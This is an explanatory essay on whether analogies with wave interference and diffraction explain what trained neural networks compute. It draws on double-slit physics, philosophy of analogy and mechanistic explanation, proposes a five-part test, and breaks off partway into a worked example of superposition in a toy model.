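# Analogies between neural networks and physical interference, and what they fail to explain

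## What wave interference is and what a neural network computes

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. Engineers design a training process rather than writing out the rules these programs follow. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, which the program uses to perform its task. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms inside.

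Neural networks are opaque, so people often explain them by comparing them to a more familiar system, and waves are a popular choice. Some writers describe neurons as interfering with one another, or features as emerging like diffraction patterns. Others borrow from quantum mechanics and describe the meanings of words as being in superposition. A few of these comparisons are exact, but many are loose, and telling them apart takes a working knowledge of both the physics and neural networks.

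### Two slits

A wave is a repeating disturbance, such as the height of water in a trough or the electric field in a beam of light. Its amplitude is the size of the swing from rest to crest. Its phase is an angle that measures how far along its cycle the wave is at a given place and time, with 0° at a crest, 180° at a trough and 360° at the next crest. The wavelength, λ, is the length of one full cycle, so the phase changes by 360° over each wavelength. Wave interference occurs where two waves overlap: their displacements add, and the result at each point depends on their relative phase.

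The English physician and physicist Thomas Young demonstrated wave interference with light in 1801. *Young's Double-Slit Interference*, by Ling, Sanny and Moebs, describes how he passed sunlight through one pinhole, let the emerging beam fall on two more, and saw a pattern of bright and dark spots on a screen beyond them. Textbooks now use narrow slits and light of a single colour, which gives clear stripes called fringes.

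The first pinhole acts as a single small source for both later openings, so the two waves keep a constant phase relation. Physicists call such waves coherent. Light from two separate lamps has no constant phase relation, so it produces no fringes and the two brightnesses add.

The brightness of a fringe is its intensity, the energy that arrives per second, and this is proportional to the square of the amplitude. To find it for two waves, *Interference*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, uses a picture. Draw each wave as an arrow whose length is the amplitude (A₁ or A₂) and whose angle is the phase (φ₁ or φ₂). Both arrows turn at the same rate as time passes, so the angle between them never changes and one can freeze the picture. The first arrow then reaches A₁cos φ₁ across and A₁sin φ₁ up, and likewise for the second. Placing them end to end and applying Pythagoras gives the squared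 length of the total:

(A₁cos φ₁ + A₂cos φ₂)² + (A₁sin φ₁ + A₂sin φ₂)²

Multiply this out. Since cos² + sin² = 1 for any angle, the squared terms reduce to A₁² + A₂². The cross terms are 2·A₁·A₂·(cos φ₁cos φ₂ + sin φ₁sin φ₂), and the bracket equals the cosine of the difference between the two angles. So:

intensity = A₁² + A₂² + 2·A₁·A₂·cos(phase difference)

The first two terms are the intensities each slit would produce alone. The third is the interference effect in the strict sense, which is the actual intensity minus the sum of those two. Physicists call the interference constructive when this difference is positive and destructive when it is negative.

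For two waves of amplitude 1, the formula becomes 2 + 2·cos(phase difference):

| Phase difference | Interference term | Intensity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | +2 | 4 |
| 60° | +1 | 3 |
| 90° | 0 | 2 |
| 120° | −1 | 1 |
| 180° | −2 | 0 |

Each wave alone has intensity 1, and together they give anything from 0 to 4. The course notes *Interference and Double-Slit Intensity* compare two coherent sources, which average 2 across the screen, with two incoherent ones, which give 2 everywhere. The total power is the same in both cases, so no energy is lost in the dark places, and coherence only changes where the power lands. Complete darkness requires waves of equal amplitude; with amplitudes 3 and 1, the intensity ranges from 4 to 16.

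What turns this sum into a row of stripes is geometry. Light from the two slits travels different distances to most points on the screen. In a direction at angle θ from straight ahead, the difference is d·sin θ, where d is the distance between the slits. Each extra wavelength of path adds one full cycle, so the phase difference is 360° × d·sin θ/λ. A bright fringe appears wherever the extra path is a whole number of wavelengths, and a dark one halfway between. If the screen is far away, at distance L, the angles are small and sin θ is close to y/L, where y is the distance along the screen from the central fringe. OpenStax's *Mathematics of Interference* uses this approximation to put the bright fringes at whole-number multiples of

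fringe spacing = λL/d

If green light of 500 nanometres passes through two slits 0.25 mm apart onto a screen 1 metre away, the bright bands are 2 mm apart (0.0005 mm × 1000 mm ÷ 0.25 mm). A point 1 mm from the centre is dark. At 0.5 mm from the centre, the phase difference is 90° and the intensity is 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Increasing the slit separation to 0.5 mm shrinks the fringe spacing to 1 mm. Real two-slit fringes must get narrower as the slits move apart, which is easy to get backwards. This gives a useful check on any report of two-slit fringes somewhere unexpected.

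The same relation also works in reverse, giving the wavelength from the slit spacing and the angle of a bright line. In an OpenStax example, laser light passes through slits 0.01 mm apart and the third bright line appears at 10.95° from the beam. These values give a wavelength of 633 nanometres, the red of a common helium-neon laser.

### Diffraction, and what quantum mechanics adds

Diffraction is the way a wave bends and spreads when it passes through a gap or meets the edge of an obstacle. It is why a voice carries through a doorway to someone out of sight. Even a single slit produces a pattern of light, with a broad bright centre and narrower, dimmer bands on either side (Ling, Sanny and Moebs, *Single-Slit Diffraction*).

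Treating the slit as a row of many small sources, all in step, explains the dark bands. In the direction where light from the bottom edge travels exactly one wavelength further than light from the top edge, light from each source in the upper half arrives half a wavelength out of step with light from a matching source in the lower half. Each pair cancels, so the screen is dark there. With a narrower slit, the one-wavelength difference occurs at a steeper angle, so the pattern is wider.

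Diffraction follows the same arithmetic as two-slit interference, with more sources. The University of Vermont's *Diffraction And Interference Investigation* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the difference between the words "interference" and "diffraction": "It is just a question of usage". People tend to say interference for two or a few sources and diffraction for many. Comparing something in a network to a diffraction pattern therefore implies the same things as comparing it to interference.

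Quantum mechanics applies the same arithmetic to the probability of detecting a particle. *Quantum Behavior*, another chapter of The Feynman Lectures, compares three imagined experiments in which bullets, water waves and electrons pass through a wall with two holes. With bullets, the probability of a hit at some spot with both holes open is the sum of the probabilities for each hole. With water waves, the intensity follows the formula above. Electrons, unlike anything in everyday experience, arrive one at a time and always whole, as bullets do, yet the pattern of where they land shows interference fringes, as with waves. At some spots, fewer electrons arrive when the second hole is opened.

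Physicists get the right tally by assigning each route a complex number, called a probability amplitude. A complex number has a size and an angle, like the arrow in the earlier derivation. To find the probability, they add the amplitudes for the two routes and square the size of the total. If both amplitudes are 0.1, each route alone has probability 0.01, but together they give 0.2² = 0.04, twice the sum of the separate probabilities. If the amplitudes are 0.1 and −0.1, they cancel and the probability is zero. If an apparatus can determine which hole each electron went through, the fringes disappear and the probabilities add, as they do for bullets.

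Feynman's later path-integral formulation of quantum mechanics extends the sum to every path a particle could take. Experimenters are still testing it, and Dumé (2026), in *Single photon measurements confirm Richard Feynman's vision of quantum mechanics*, reports a laboratory observation of its foundational postulates.

The physicist Matt Strassler thinks it is a mistake to picture the electron as a kind of ripple, even though the same formula describes both. The wave function assigns an amplitude to each possible position of a particle, and Strassler (2025), in *Quantum Interference 1*, points out that it exists in an abstract space of possibilities, not in physical space. The difference is easy to miss for one particle, but the wave function of two particles depends on both positions at once, so no single ripple in physical space corresponds to it. "Interference" in physics therefore covers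 two conceptually different things that obey the same equation, and anyone comparing it with neural networks has to specify which one they mean.

### Neurons, layers and training

*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (Heightman and Płodzień, 2025) defines a neural network as a tunable non-linear function. A large set of adjustable values determines how the network converts input numbers into output numbers.

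The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a separate weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Then it applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

Suppose the inputs are the brightnesses of three neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are −1, 2 and −1 with a bias of −0.5. Where a thin bright line crosses the picture, the pixels might read 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The total is

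(−1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.8

and ReLU leaves it alone, so the activation is 0.8. On an evenly bright patch, where all three pixels read 0.9, the total is −0.9 + 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the activation is 0. The outer pixels have exactly cancelled the middle one, and the bias has pushed the total below zero. This neuron responds to thin bright lines and ignores flat brightness.

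A layer is a set of such neurons, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Stacking layers is useful because of the kink in ReLU. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without a non-linear step a hundred layers could compute nothing more than one layer could. With that step and enough neurons, a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. Heightman and Płodzień present this result, the universal approximation theorem, as the source of the method's power. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it does not determine which weights training will find.

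Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the correct answer for the bright line is 1 and the neuron gave 0.8, the squared error is 0.04. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the error changes with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Here the slope for each weight is 2 × (0.8 − 1) times that weight's input, which gives −0.08, −0.36 and −0.12, and the slope for the bias is −0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −0.992, 2.036 and −0.988, and the bias becomes −0.46. The same three pixels now produce about 0.88, and the squared error falls to about 0.015.

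Real training repeats this over a great many examples, for networks that can have billions of weights or more. No one specifies that a given neuron should respond to lines, so if it ends up doing so, that is because the small steps happened to lead there.

A feature is a property that a network represents in this way, such as the presence of a bright line. A feature can involve several neurons. The activations of a two-neuron layer are a point on a plane, and a feature can be a direction on that plane that runs along neither axis, such as (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present, one multiplies each activation by the matching component of the direction and adds the results, so activations of 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The calculation is the same in larger layers, where the space has thousands of dimensions.

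Directions are the usual picture because, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers kept finding single neurons that responded to several kinds of thing. The picture has limits. The same review finds good support for the view that networks represent some concepts as directions, and cites counterexamples to the stronger view that they represent all concepts this way. Nor does the field have a satisfying formal definition of a feature. "A property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations" is a working definition, and the word "usually" is there for a reason. (When features share overlapping directions, researchers call the resulting error interference too, which is a separate use of the word.)

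### Adding and cancelling without waves

The analogy with waves comes from the weighted sum. The neuron above gave 0 on a patch where every pixel was bright, much as a dark fringe gets no light although both slits are lit. Contributions cancel in both cases, so the neuron's result might also be called destructive interference.

Cancellation is weak evidence that a system behaves like a wave. ComPADRE's *Two-slit interference*, a teaching page for physics students, explains that if adding more of a signal can make the result smaller, the signal must be able to take both positive and negative values. This was a momentous discovery about light, but it is unsurprising in a neuron, whose weights can be negative by design. A bank account meets the same condition, since a credit of 100 and a debit of 100 cancel, yet it involves no waves.

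A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that wave addition is also signed addition. At any instant and any point on Young's screen, the total field along a given direction is just the sum of two signed numbers. The distinctive part of wave interference must therefore be where those numbers come from and what happens to their total.

In wave interference, the numbers come from a phase that varies with position by a fixed rule, one full cycle per wavelength of path. The wavelength λ and the positions of the slits and the screen therefore determine the relative phase everywhere. Someone who has measured the 2 mm spacing in the example above can predict that there is a dark band 7 mm from the centre, and can also predict what will happen to it when the slits move. The three weights in the example, −1, 2, −1, work well for finding lines, but no comparable rule determines the third weight from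 the first two.

Light waves and ReLU neurons also differ in how the sum determines the output. A screen or camera responds to the square of the summed wave, so the overall sign has no effect, and two troughs arriving together make the screen as bright as two crests. In a ReLU neuron with no bias, contributions of +1 and +1 give an activation of 2, while −1 and −1 give 0. Squaring would give 4 both times. Doubling every input to this neuron doubles its activation, whereas doubling both waves makes the light four times as intense.

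The intensity formula holds for any two arrows added together, whatever they stand for, so it is weaker evidence of wave interference than it looks. If we treat a layer's lists of activations for two different inputs as arrows of lengths A₁ and A₂, the squared length of their sum is A₁² + A₂² + 2·A₁·A₂·cos(angle between them). Two arrows of length 1 at 60° give 3, as in the table. But here the angle measures how similar the two lists are. It does not advance steadily with position along a screen, and a network need not have anything that corresponds to a screen. Finding this formula in a network shows only that vectors were added there, which was already known.

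A neural network could still use interference. By the universal approximation theorem, a network can approximate cosines and squares to any accuracy, so training might in principle produce quantities that behave as phases. Networks built from optical parts contain physical waves. But an ordinary network is defined only by signed sums and an activation function with a kink at zero, so anyone who says that a particular one works by interference has to find the phase, the wavelength and the squared sum in it.

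## When an analogy counts as an explanation

The phase, the wavelength and the squared sum matter because interference fringes depend on them. A network might resemble a pair of slits in many other ways without helping anyone understand how the network works. Philosophers of science have long tried to distinguish resemblances that support a conclusion from those that don't. They have also asked when a model explains a system and when it only describes it. The two questions need separate treatment because an analogy can make a hypothesis worth testing without explaining anything.

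### Hesse's table

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support a further similarity. The familiar system is the source, and the one under study is the target. In 1785, for example, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons, so it is not unreasonable to suppose that they have inhabitants too.

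In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave such arguments a standard layout, with the source in the left column, the target in the right, and corresponding items side by side. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two systems. Vertical relations link the items within one system, usually as cause and effect. For example, the Earth and Mars both have moons, which is a horizontal relation. Listing such similarities cannot establish whether a moon helps make a planet habitable, because that is a vertical relation.

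Hesse also used terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion of the argument always comes from the neutral analogy. For the claim that neurons are like slits, the table might look like this:

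| Light through two slits (source) | Neurons feeding a later neuron (target) | Analogy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light from both slits reaches the same point on a screen | Activations from several neurons reach the same later neuron | Positive |
| The contributions have signs, and they add or cancel | The weighted activations have signs, and they add or cancel | Positive |
| The screen responds to the square of the total | A ReLU neuron keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero | Negative |
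| Wavelength and geometry fix all the contributions together | Each connection has a weight of its own, which training can change | Negative |
| Phase advances by one cycle per wavelength of path | Some quantity in the trained network may advance in the same regular way | Neutral |
| Wavelength and slit spacing determine where the bands fall | Two measurable quantities may determine which inputs the network responds to | Neutral (the conclusion) |

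The vertical relations in the left column form a chain from path difference through phase, addition and squaring to the bands on the screen. The positive analogy covers only the addition step. The neutral rows cover where the signed numbers come from, and the negative rows cover what happens to their sum.

### What makes an analogy strong

Logic textbooks often recommend judging an analogy by counting the similarities that strengthen it and the differences that weaken it. Benjamin Franklin's prediction about lightning fits this rule. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its colour, crooked path and smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts the laboratory fluid, so Franklin correctly expected it to attract lightning too.

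Counting the matches between two systems can also support absurd conclusions. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", among line segments. Under both relations, everything matches itself, if one thing matches a second then the second matches the first, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes from these shared rules that lines of equal length do too. Light and neurons share signed addition, as do bank accounts, and this is the same kind of match.

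Hesse therefore set three conditions. The two systems must share some observable properties, the relations among the source's own properties must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the source. By this standard, the theory that heat is a fluid lost its support when physicists found that heat is not conserved, since conservation is central to how fluids flow. Bartha thinks the conditions are broadly right but too strict. Franklin, for example, knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the thirteenth. Electric current and water in a pipe are analogous because their equations have the same form, with voltage difference proportional to current and pressure difference proportional to flow rate. Which differences are essential also depends on what one wants to conclude.

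In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes how people line up the relations between things, whether or not the things are alike. They prefer whole systems of relations tied together by causes or mathematical laws, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. By this standard, it does not matter that a slit is a gap in a sheet of metal and a neuron is a calculation. The analogy improves as more of the chain from path difference to bands has a counterpart in the network. Gentner also requires that an inference not contradict what is already known about the target, which rules out treating a ReLU neuron's output as the brightness on a screen.

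However, people think of a structural match more easily when it also has surface similarities. Gentner reports a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to argue a case about a scenario analogous to a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it didn't.

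Systematicity can also favour the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars, which is also frozen, matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer match gives a weaker reason to expect life. Bartha takes this example from the literature and adds a difficulty that the philosopher Dirk Schlimm found in mathematics. When there are many objects and few kinds of relation between them, the objects can be matched in several equally systematic ways.

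A neural network has many parts but few kinds of relation between them. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs, and every pair feeds the next layer in the same way, so any pair could represent the two slits in a double-slit experiment. Someone who chooses the pair after looking at the activations can keep searching until one seems to fit the analogy.

Bartha's articulation model sets two conditions on an argument by analogy. The first concerns the vertical relations: the arguer must spell out how, in the source, the known similarities lead to the feature in the conclusion. Bartha calls this connection the prior association, and it can be a causal chain, a statistical link or a proof. The second condition is a potential for generalisation, meaning that nothing essential to the prior association is known to be missing from the target.

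One of Bartha's examples starts from the fact that, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge this, one has to know why the square has the largest area. The perimeter fixes the sum of the two sides, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. That holds for three numbers as well as for two. In a box with edges x, y and z, the surface area fixes the sum xy + yz + zx. The product of those three terms is x²y²z², the square of the volume. So the volume is largest when the three terms are equal, which makes the box a cube. The proof carries over, but the sides of the rectangle correspond to the faces of the box rather than to its edges, which look like the obvious match.

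For two slits, the prior association is the derivation of the fringe pattern, and adding the waves is only one step in it. Anyone who argues from cancellation in a network to fringe-like features therefore leaves out most of that derivation.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones. Bad ones often look strong until someone learns more about the target. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, the ether. Requiring the analogy to rest on causal relations would not have exposed the error, because the wave motion of sound is causally connected with the air that carries it.

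Norton argues instead that each analogical inference rests on a particular fact about the two systems, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright part, as sunlit peaks do on Earth at dawn. He could infer that these were lunar mountains because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on the moon, and the resemblance to Earth was a convenient way to express this. Galileo used that fact and some geometry to calculate that the highest peaks rose about four miles.

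Norton's other main example shows how engineers treat an analogy as something to measure. When a hot gas flows through a cooler pipe, it loses momentum to the walls by friction and also loses heat to them. Osborne Reynolds, the nineteenth-century engineer who founded the study of such processes, proposed that the same mechanism transports both. In its exact form, the Reynolds analogy is an equation between two dimensionless numbers, the friction factor f and the Stanton number St, which measures heat transfer:

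f/8 = St

A friction factor of 0.02 gives a Stanton number of 0.0025. This is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Researchers could test the equation by experiment, without weighing similarities against differences. They found that it is a rather poor approximation for turbulent gases and fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal rule exists, but objects that scientists often learn the fact of analogy only at the end of an inquiry. If they already knew it, they would have less need of the analogy. This applies to wave comparisons for neural networks, since we don't know at the start whether a trained network contains anything like a phase. The comparison might be a reason to look for one. But Bartha claims only that analogical arguments can show a conjecture is plausible,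 which helps people decide what to explore, so he and Norton both leave confirmation to facts about the target.

### Surface and depth

In a similar dispute about artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) that things that look alike need not work alike. The beads of solder on a circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus, and both devices add. But the chip adds because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that their transistors would perform it, and it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. Yudkowsky advised asking how a thing works inside, and trying to explain it to someone who has never heard of the thing it resembles.

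Yudkowsky's main example was the hope that neural networks would be intelligent because they resemble brains. Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems, so the resemblance he dismissed did point towards something that works. His logical objection still holds, because someone who knows only that a network is like a brain can't explain how it translates a sentence, or what to change when it translates one badly.

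The economist Robin Hanson, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), objected that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs its length, head mass and recoil, and can ignore its colour. Colour and texture matter, and recoil does not, when deciding whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing a hammer to a mask of similar colour is therefore superficial for someone packing a toolbox but apt for a decorator. Hanson's test is whether the chosen features offer relevant insight for the purpose at hand.

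Hanson seems right about this, and it makes the wave analogy easier to judge. Slits are a good comparison for a student who needs to see how two active sources can cancel in some places. When the aim is to explain what a network has learned, the relevant features are those that make it respond to some inputs and not to others. Signed addition does not distinguish one trained network from another, so it is a surface feature for this purpose, even though it is fundamental to the arithmetic.

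### Describing and explaining

Choosing relevant features still doesn't guarantee an explanation. In the nineteenth century, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 364.56 nanometres × n²/(n² − 4)

In Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, n = 3 gives 656.2 nanometres, a red line, and n = 4 gives 486.1, a blue-green one. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), uses the formula as an example of a model that predicts accurately but explains nothing, because it contains no reason why the lines fall there. Some physicists in Balmer's time thought the lines came from atoms vibrating like tuning forks, and searched them for the patterns of frequencies that such oscillators produce. Although this analogy compared one kind of wave with another, it misidentified the cause, and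 quantum theory later provided an entirely different account.

Craver's main case comes from neuroscience. A nerve signal, or action potential, is a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, from around −65 millivolts up to about +35 and back. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the current I that crosses the membrane when the voltage V changes:

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³·h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

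The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage current. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each G is the maximum conductance, or ease of flow, for one kind of current. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leakage currents stop. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 with voltage and time. The equation reproduced the nerve signal's shape, threshold and speed, and the work earned a Nobel Prize.

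The expression m³h can be read physically. Suppose sodium can pass only when three particles in the membrane have moved into place, each with probability m, and a blocking particle is out of the way, with probability h. The chance of an open path is then m × m × m × h. Hodgkin and Huxley had roughly this picture in mind, but they wrote that the success of their equations was no evidence for it. Equations of a very different form would probably have fitted the data equally well.

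In the following decades, researchers including Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong investigated the idea that sodium and potassium ions pass through separate protein channels with gates. Biochemists later isolated and sequenced the channels. Blocking the sodium channels with a poison, tetrodotoxin, stops the signal. Craver dates the explanation of the action potential from these discoveries. He calls the original reading of m³h a how-possibly model because it describes parts that would produce the behaviour if they existed, whereas a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it.

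Inferring a wave from a cosine in a network's activations is a mistake much like inferring particles from m³h in a nerve. Vocabulary can make the mistake harder to notice. Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can stand in for an activity that nobody has yet identified. "Interfere" can also be a filler term if the speaker can't explain what one neuron does to the next.

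Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan turned the distinction into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. The variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or features of organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. In the slit model, the variables are wavelength, slit spacing, screen distance and phase. Someone who uses the model to explain a network therefore has to say what each variable corresponds to in the network, and show that changes in one of these counterparts cause changes in the others.

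For decades researchers couldn't observe the channels in a nerve cell, but a researcher with access to a network can read every weight and activation. The requirement is therefore more reasonable for networks than for brains. Meeting it is still not trivial, because the useful parts may be directions spread across thousands of neurons, and the list of weights doesn't show which directions those are.

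Craver argues that explanations are preferable to merely accurate descriptions because they give more control. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which holds that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular what would happen under an intervention. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. We can't learn the effects of an intervention from an equation alone. The formula linking a pendulum's length to its period can be solved for either quantity, even though shortening the string changes the period and not the other way around.

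The line-detecting neuron with weights −1, 2 and −1 is a simple example. If the account is right about the middle weight's role, setting that weight to zero should stop the neuron from activating. On the thin bright line, this change lowers the total from 0.8 to −0.2 + 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −1, so the activation is 0.

An explanation also needs more than successful interventions. Snell's law correctly predicts how far a beam of light will bend if we change the angle at which it enters a block of glass. Craver concedes that the law therefore passes the intervention test, yet it does not explain why light bends in glass. How much more an explanation needs depends on the question, and an account that covers a wider range of changes is deeper.

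### Explanations that name no parts

Some philosophers think Kaplan and Craver require too much of an explanation. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, finds that a mathematical model neuroscientists use as an explanation does not fit the mechanist framework. Ross understands it as what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls a minimal model explanation, which accounts for why systems with different components behave alike by showing that the differences don't matter. Listing the parts of each system would obscure this. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes the related argument that computational explanation in neuroscience is distinct from mechanistic explanation.

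A clear example from neural networks supports the objectors. The proof that stacking layers gains nothing without a non-linear step is a complete explanation, yet it doesn't identify any neuron or require an experiment.

Mechanists have replied that many of the supposed counterexamples are themselves mechanistic explanations. Kaplan's *Moving parts* argues that dynamical mathematics describes how the activities in a mechanism unfold over time, so an explanation can be both dynamical and mechanistic. Zednik (2011) finds that some dynamical explanations in cognitive science describe mechanisms, while others state laws or principles. Brun's later survey, *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, concludes that many, but not all, accounts of computational explanation can meet the same criteria as causal explanation.

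The reply works for some models and doesn't affect the argument about stacked layers. But that argument holds for every network without a non-linear step, whatever its weights, so it explains a limit that all such networks share but can't explain why one of them recognises lines and another recognises faces. Explaining what a particular network has learned requires identifying something that differs between it and other networks. Usually this means its parts, if a direction in the space of activations counts as a part. A minimal model could still explain why many differently built networks arrive at the same solution to one task, and the objection still has some merit there.

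### The five-part test

These requirements can be combined into a test of whether an analogy with a physical system explains what a trained network has learned:

1. Each term of the analogy names something measurable in the network, and researchers fix the correspondence in advance.
2. The laws of the source hold among those things.
3. The mapping makes a quantitative prediction that could fail and that rival accounts do not make.
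4. Intervening on the mapped parts changes the output as predicted.
5. The account would differ for a network trained on something else.

The demand for measurable terms applies Kaplan and Craver's requirement to a network. Craver also suggests ways to tell whether a part is real, such as whether several independent methods can detect it and whether it can be used to change other things. Fixing the correspondence in advance guards against the problem Schlimm noticed, that many different pairings fit equally well. Researchers can explore one network, write down which quantity is the phase and which is the wavelength, and then check the same definitions on a network they have not yet examined. Ross and Chirimuuta would dispute that every explanation needs named parts, so requiring them is contested as a general rule. The requirement is harder to dispute for the wave analogy, because its supporters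 usually do name parts when they say that neurons are the slits.

The requirement that the source's laws also hold in the target comes from Hesse's vertical relations and Bartha's prior association. In a two-slit account, for example, doubling the slit spacing must halve the fringe spacing. If the quantities labelled "slit spacing" and "fringe spacing" increase together, the labels are wrong, even if the picture shows stripes. Philosophers disagree about how far the target can differ from the source. Hesse rejected any analogy whose target lacks an essential property of the source, while Bartha would allow a difference that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Bartha's view seems better here, because an argument that uses the fringe formula needs the relations from which the formula follows, but doesn't need the network to contain a literal screen.

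The Reynolds analogy makes the kind of prediction that could fail. If an engineer measures a friction factor of 0.02, the analogy predicts a Stanton number of 0.0025, and a different reading counts against it. The formula for the squared length of a sum makes no such prediction, because it fits any two lists of activations. Rival explanations matter because, as Hodgkin and Huxley noted, a good fit is weak evidence for a mechanism when quite different mechanisms would fit as well. This condition is open to dispute too, since a correct explanation may account for facts that everyone already knew, and nobody can list every possible rival. In practice, the analogy has to be compared with the best ordinary explanation available, which for a neural network is usually one in terms of weights, sums and thresholds.

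Woodward's and Craver's work is the basis for requiring that interventions have the predicted effects. Removing almost any heavily used group of neurons will make a network perform worse, whether or not it works by interference, so a wave account needs a more specific prediction than damage. Suppose two contributions really have phases, and the output follows the intensity of their sum. If both have amplitude 1 and start in phase, shifting one by 90° should reduce the intensity from 4 to 2, and shifting it by 180° should reduce it to 0. An analogy that meets the earlier conditions but hasn't been tested this way is still a how-possibly model, though perhaps a good one. Those who accept purely mathematical explanations will reject this requirement as a universal rule, because no one can intervene on a theorem. Interventions can also mislead when they disturb more than their target, so Craver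 recommends proper controls and more than one technique.

The condition about training on something else follows from applying Woodward's question, what would have happened if things had been different, to the training itself, though no philosopher quoted here states it in those words. Suppose the three-pixel neuron had learned to detect even brightness instead of thin lines. Its weights might then be 1, 1 and 1, with a bias of −2. An evenly bright patch of 0.9 would give an activation of 0.7, and the thin line would give 0, because 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.3 − 2 is negative. An account based on the weights changes with the training and shows why the two neurons respond differently. The statement that "signals combine, reinforcing or cancelling one another" is true of both neurons, and also of a network with random weights that has learned nothing.

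In this condition, "something else" has to mean training that leads to a different ability. Networks trained on different pictures may all learn to detect lines, and a good account of line detection would then be the same for each. Read this way, the condition is the one of the five that this report can least do without, although a critic could fairly say that it restricts the question more than it offers a theory of explanation. An account that fails it may be true of every network ever built, and useful for that reason, but it explains something other than learning.

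## What interference means inside a network

In research on the insides of neural networks, "superposition" means storing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. "Feature interference" is the resulting error, in which one feature disturbs the reading of another. This usage goes back mainly to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which studies networks small enough to work through by hand. Readers who know the terms from physics often assume that the physics also applies to networks.

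### Three features in two dimensions

The toy model takes a list of n numbers, compresses it to a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to recover the original. Each input number is the strength of one feature. In a real network, a feature might be a floppy ear or the name of a famous person, but here the researchers generated artificial data. Each feature was absent with a set probability, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1.

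Every feature has a direction, which we can picture as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. To compress the list, the network scales each arrow by its feature's strength and adds the arrows together. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this total with the feature's own arrow, multiplying matching components and adding the results. Then it adds a bias and applies ReLU. If x is the input list, W the matrix whose columns are the arrows, Wᵀ the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and b the list of biases, the output is

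x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x. The matrix WᵀW holds the dot product of every arrow with every other, which for arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. When two arrows are perpendicular, their dot product is 0, so neither feature disturbs the other. But a plane can hold only two mutually perpendicular arrows, so a third feature must either overlap with another or go unstored.

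Suppose that the plane holds three arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another, with no bias. The cosine of 120° is −0.5. Each feature therefore adds its full strength to its own reading and subtracts half its strength from the other two:

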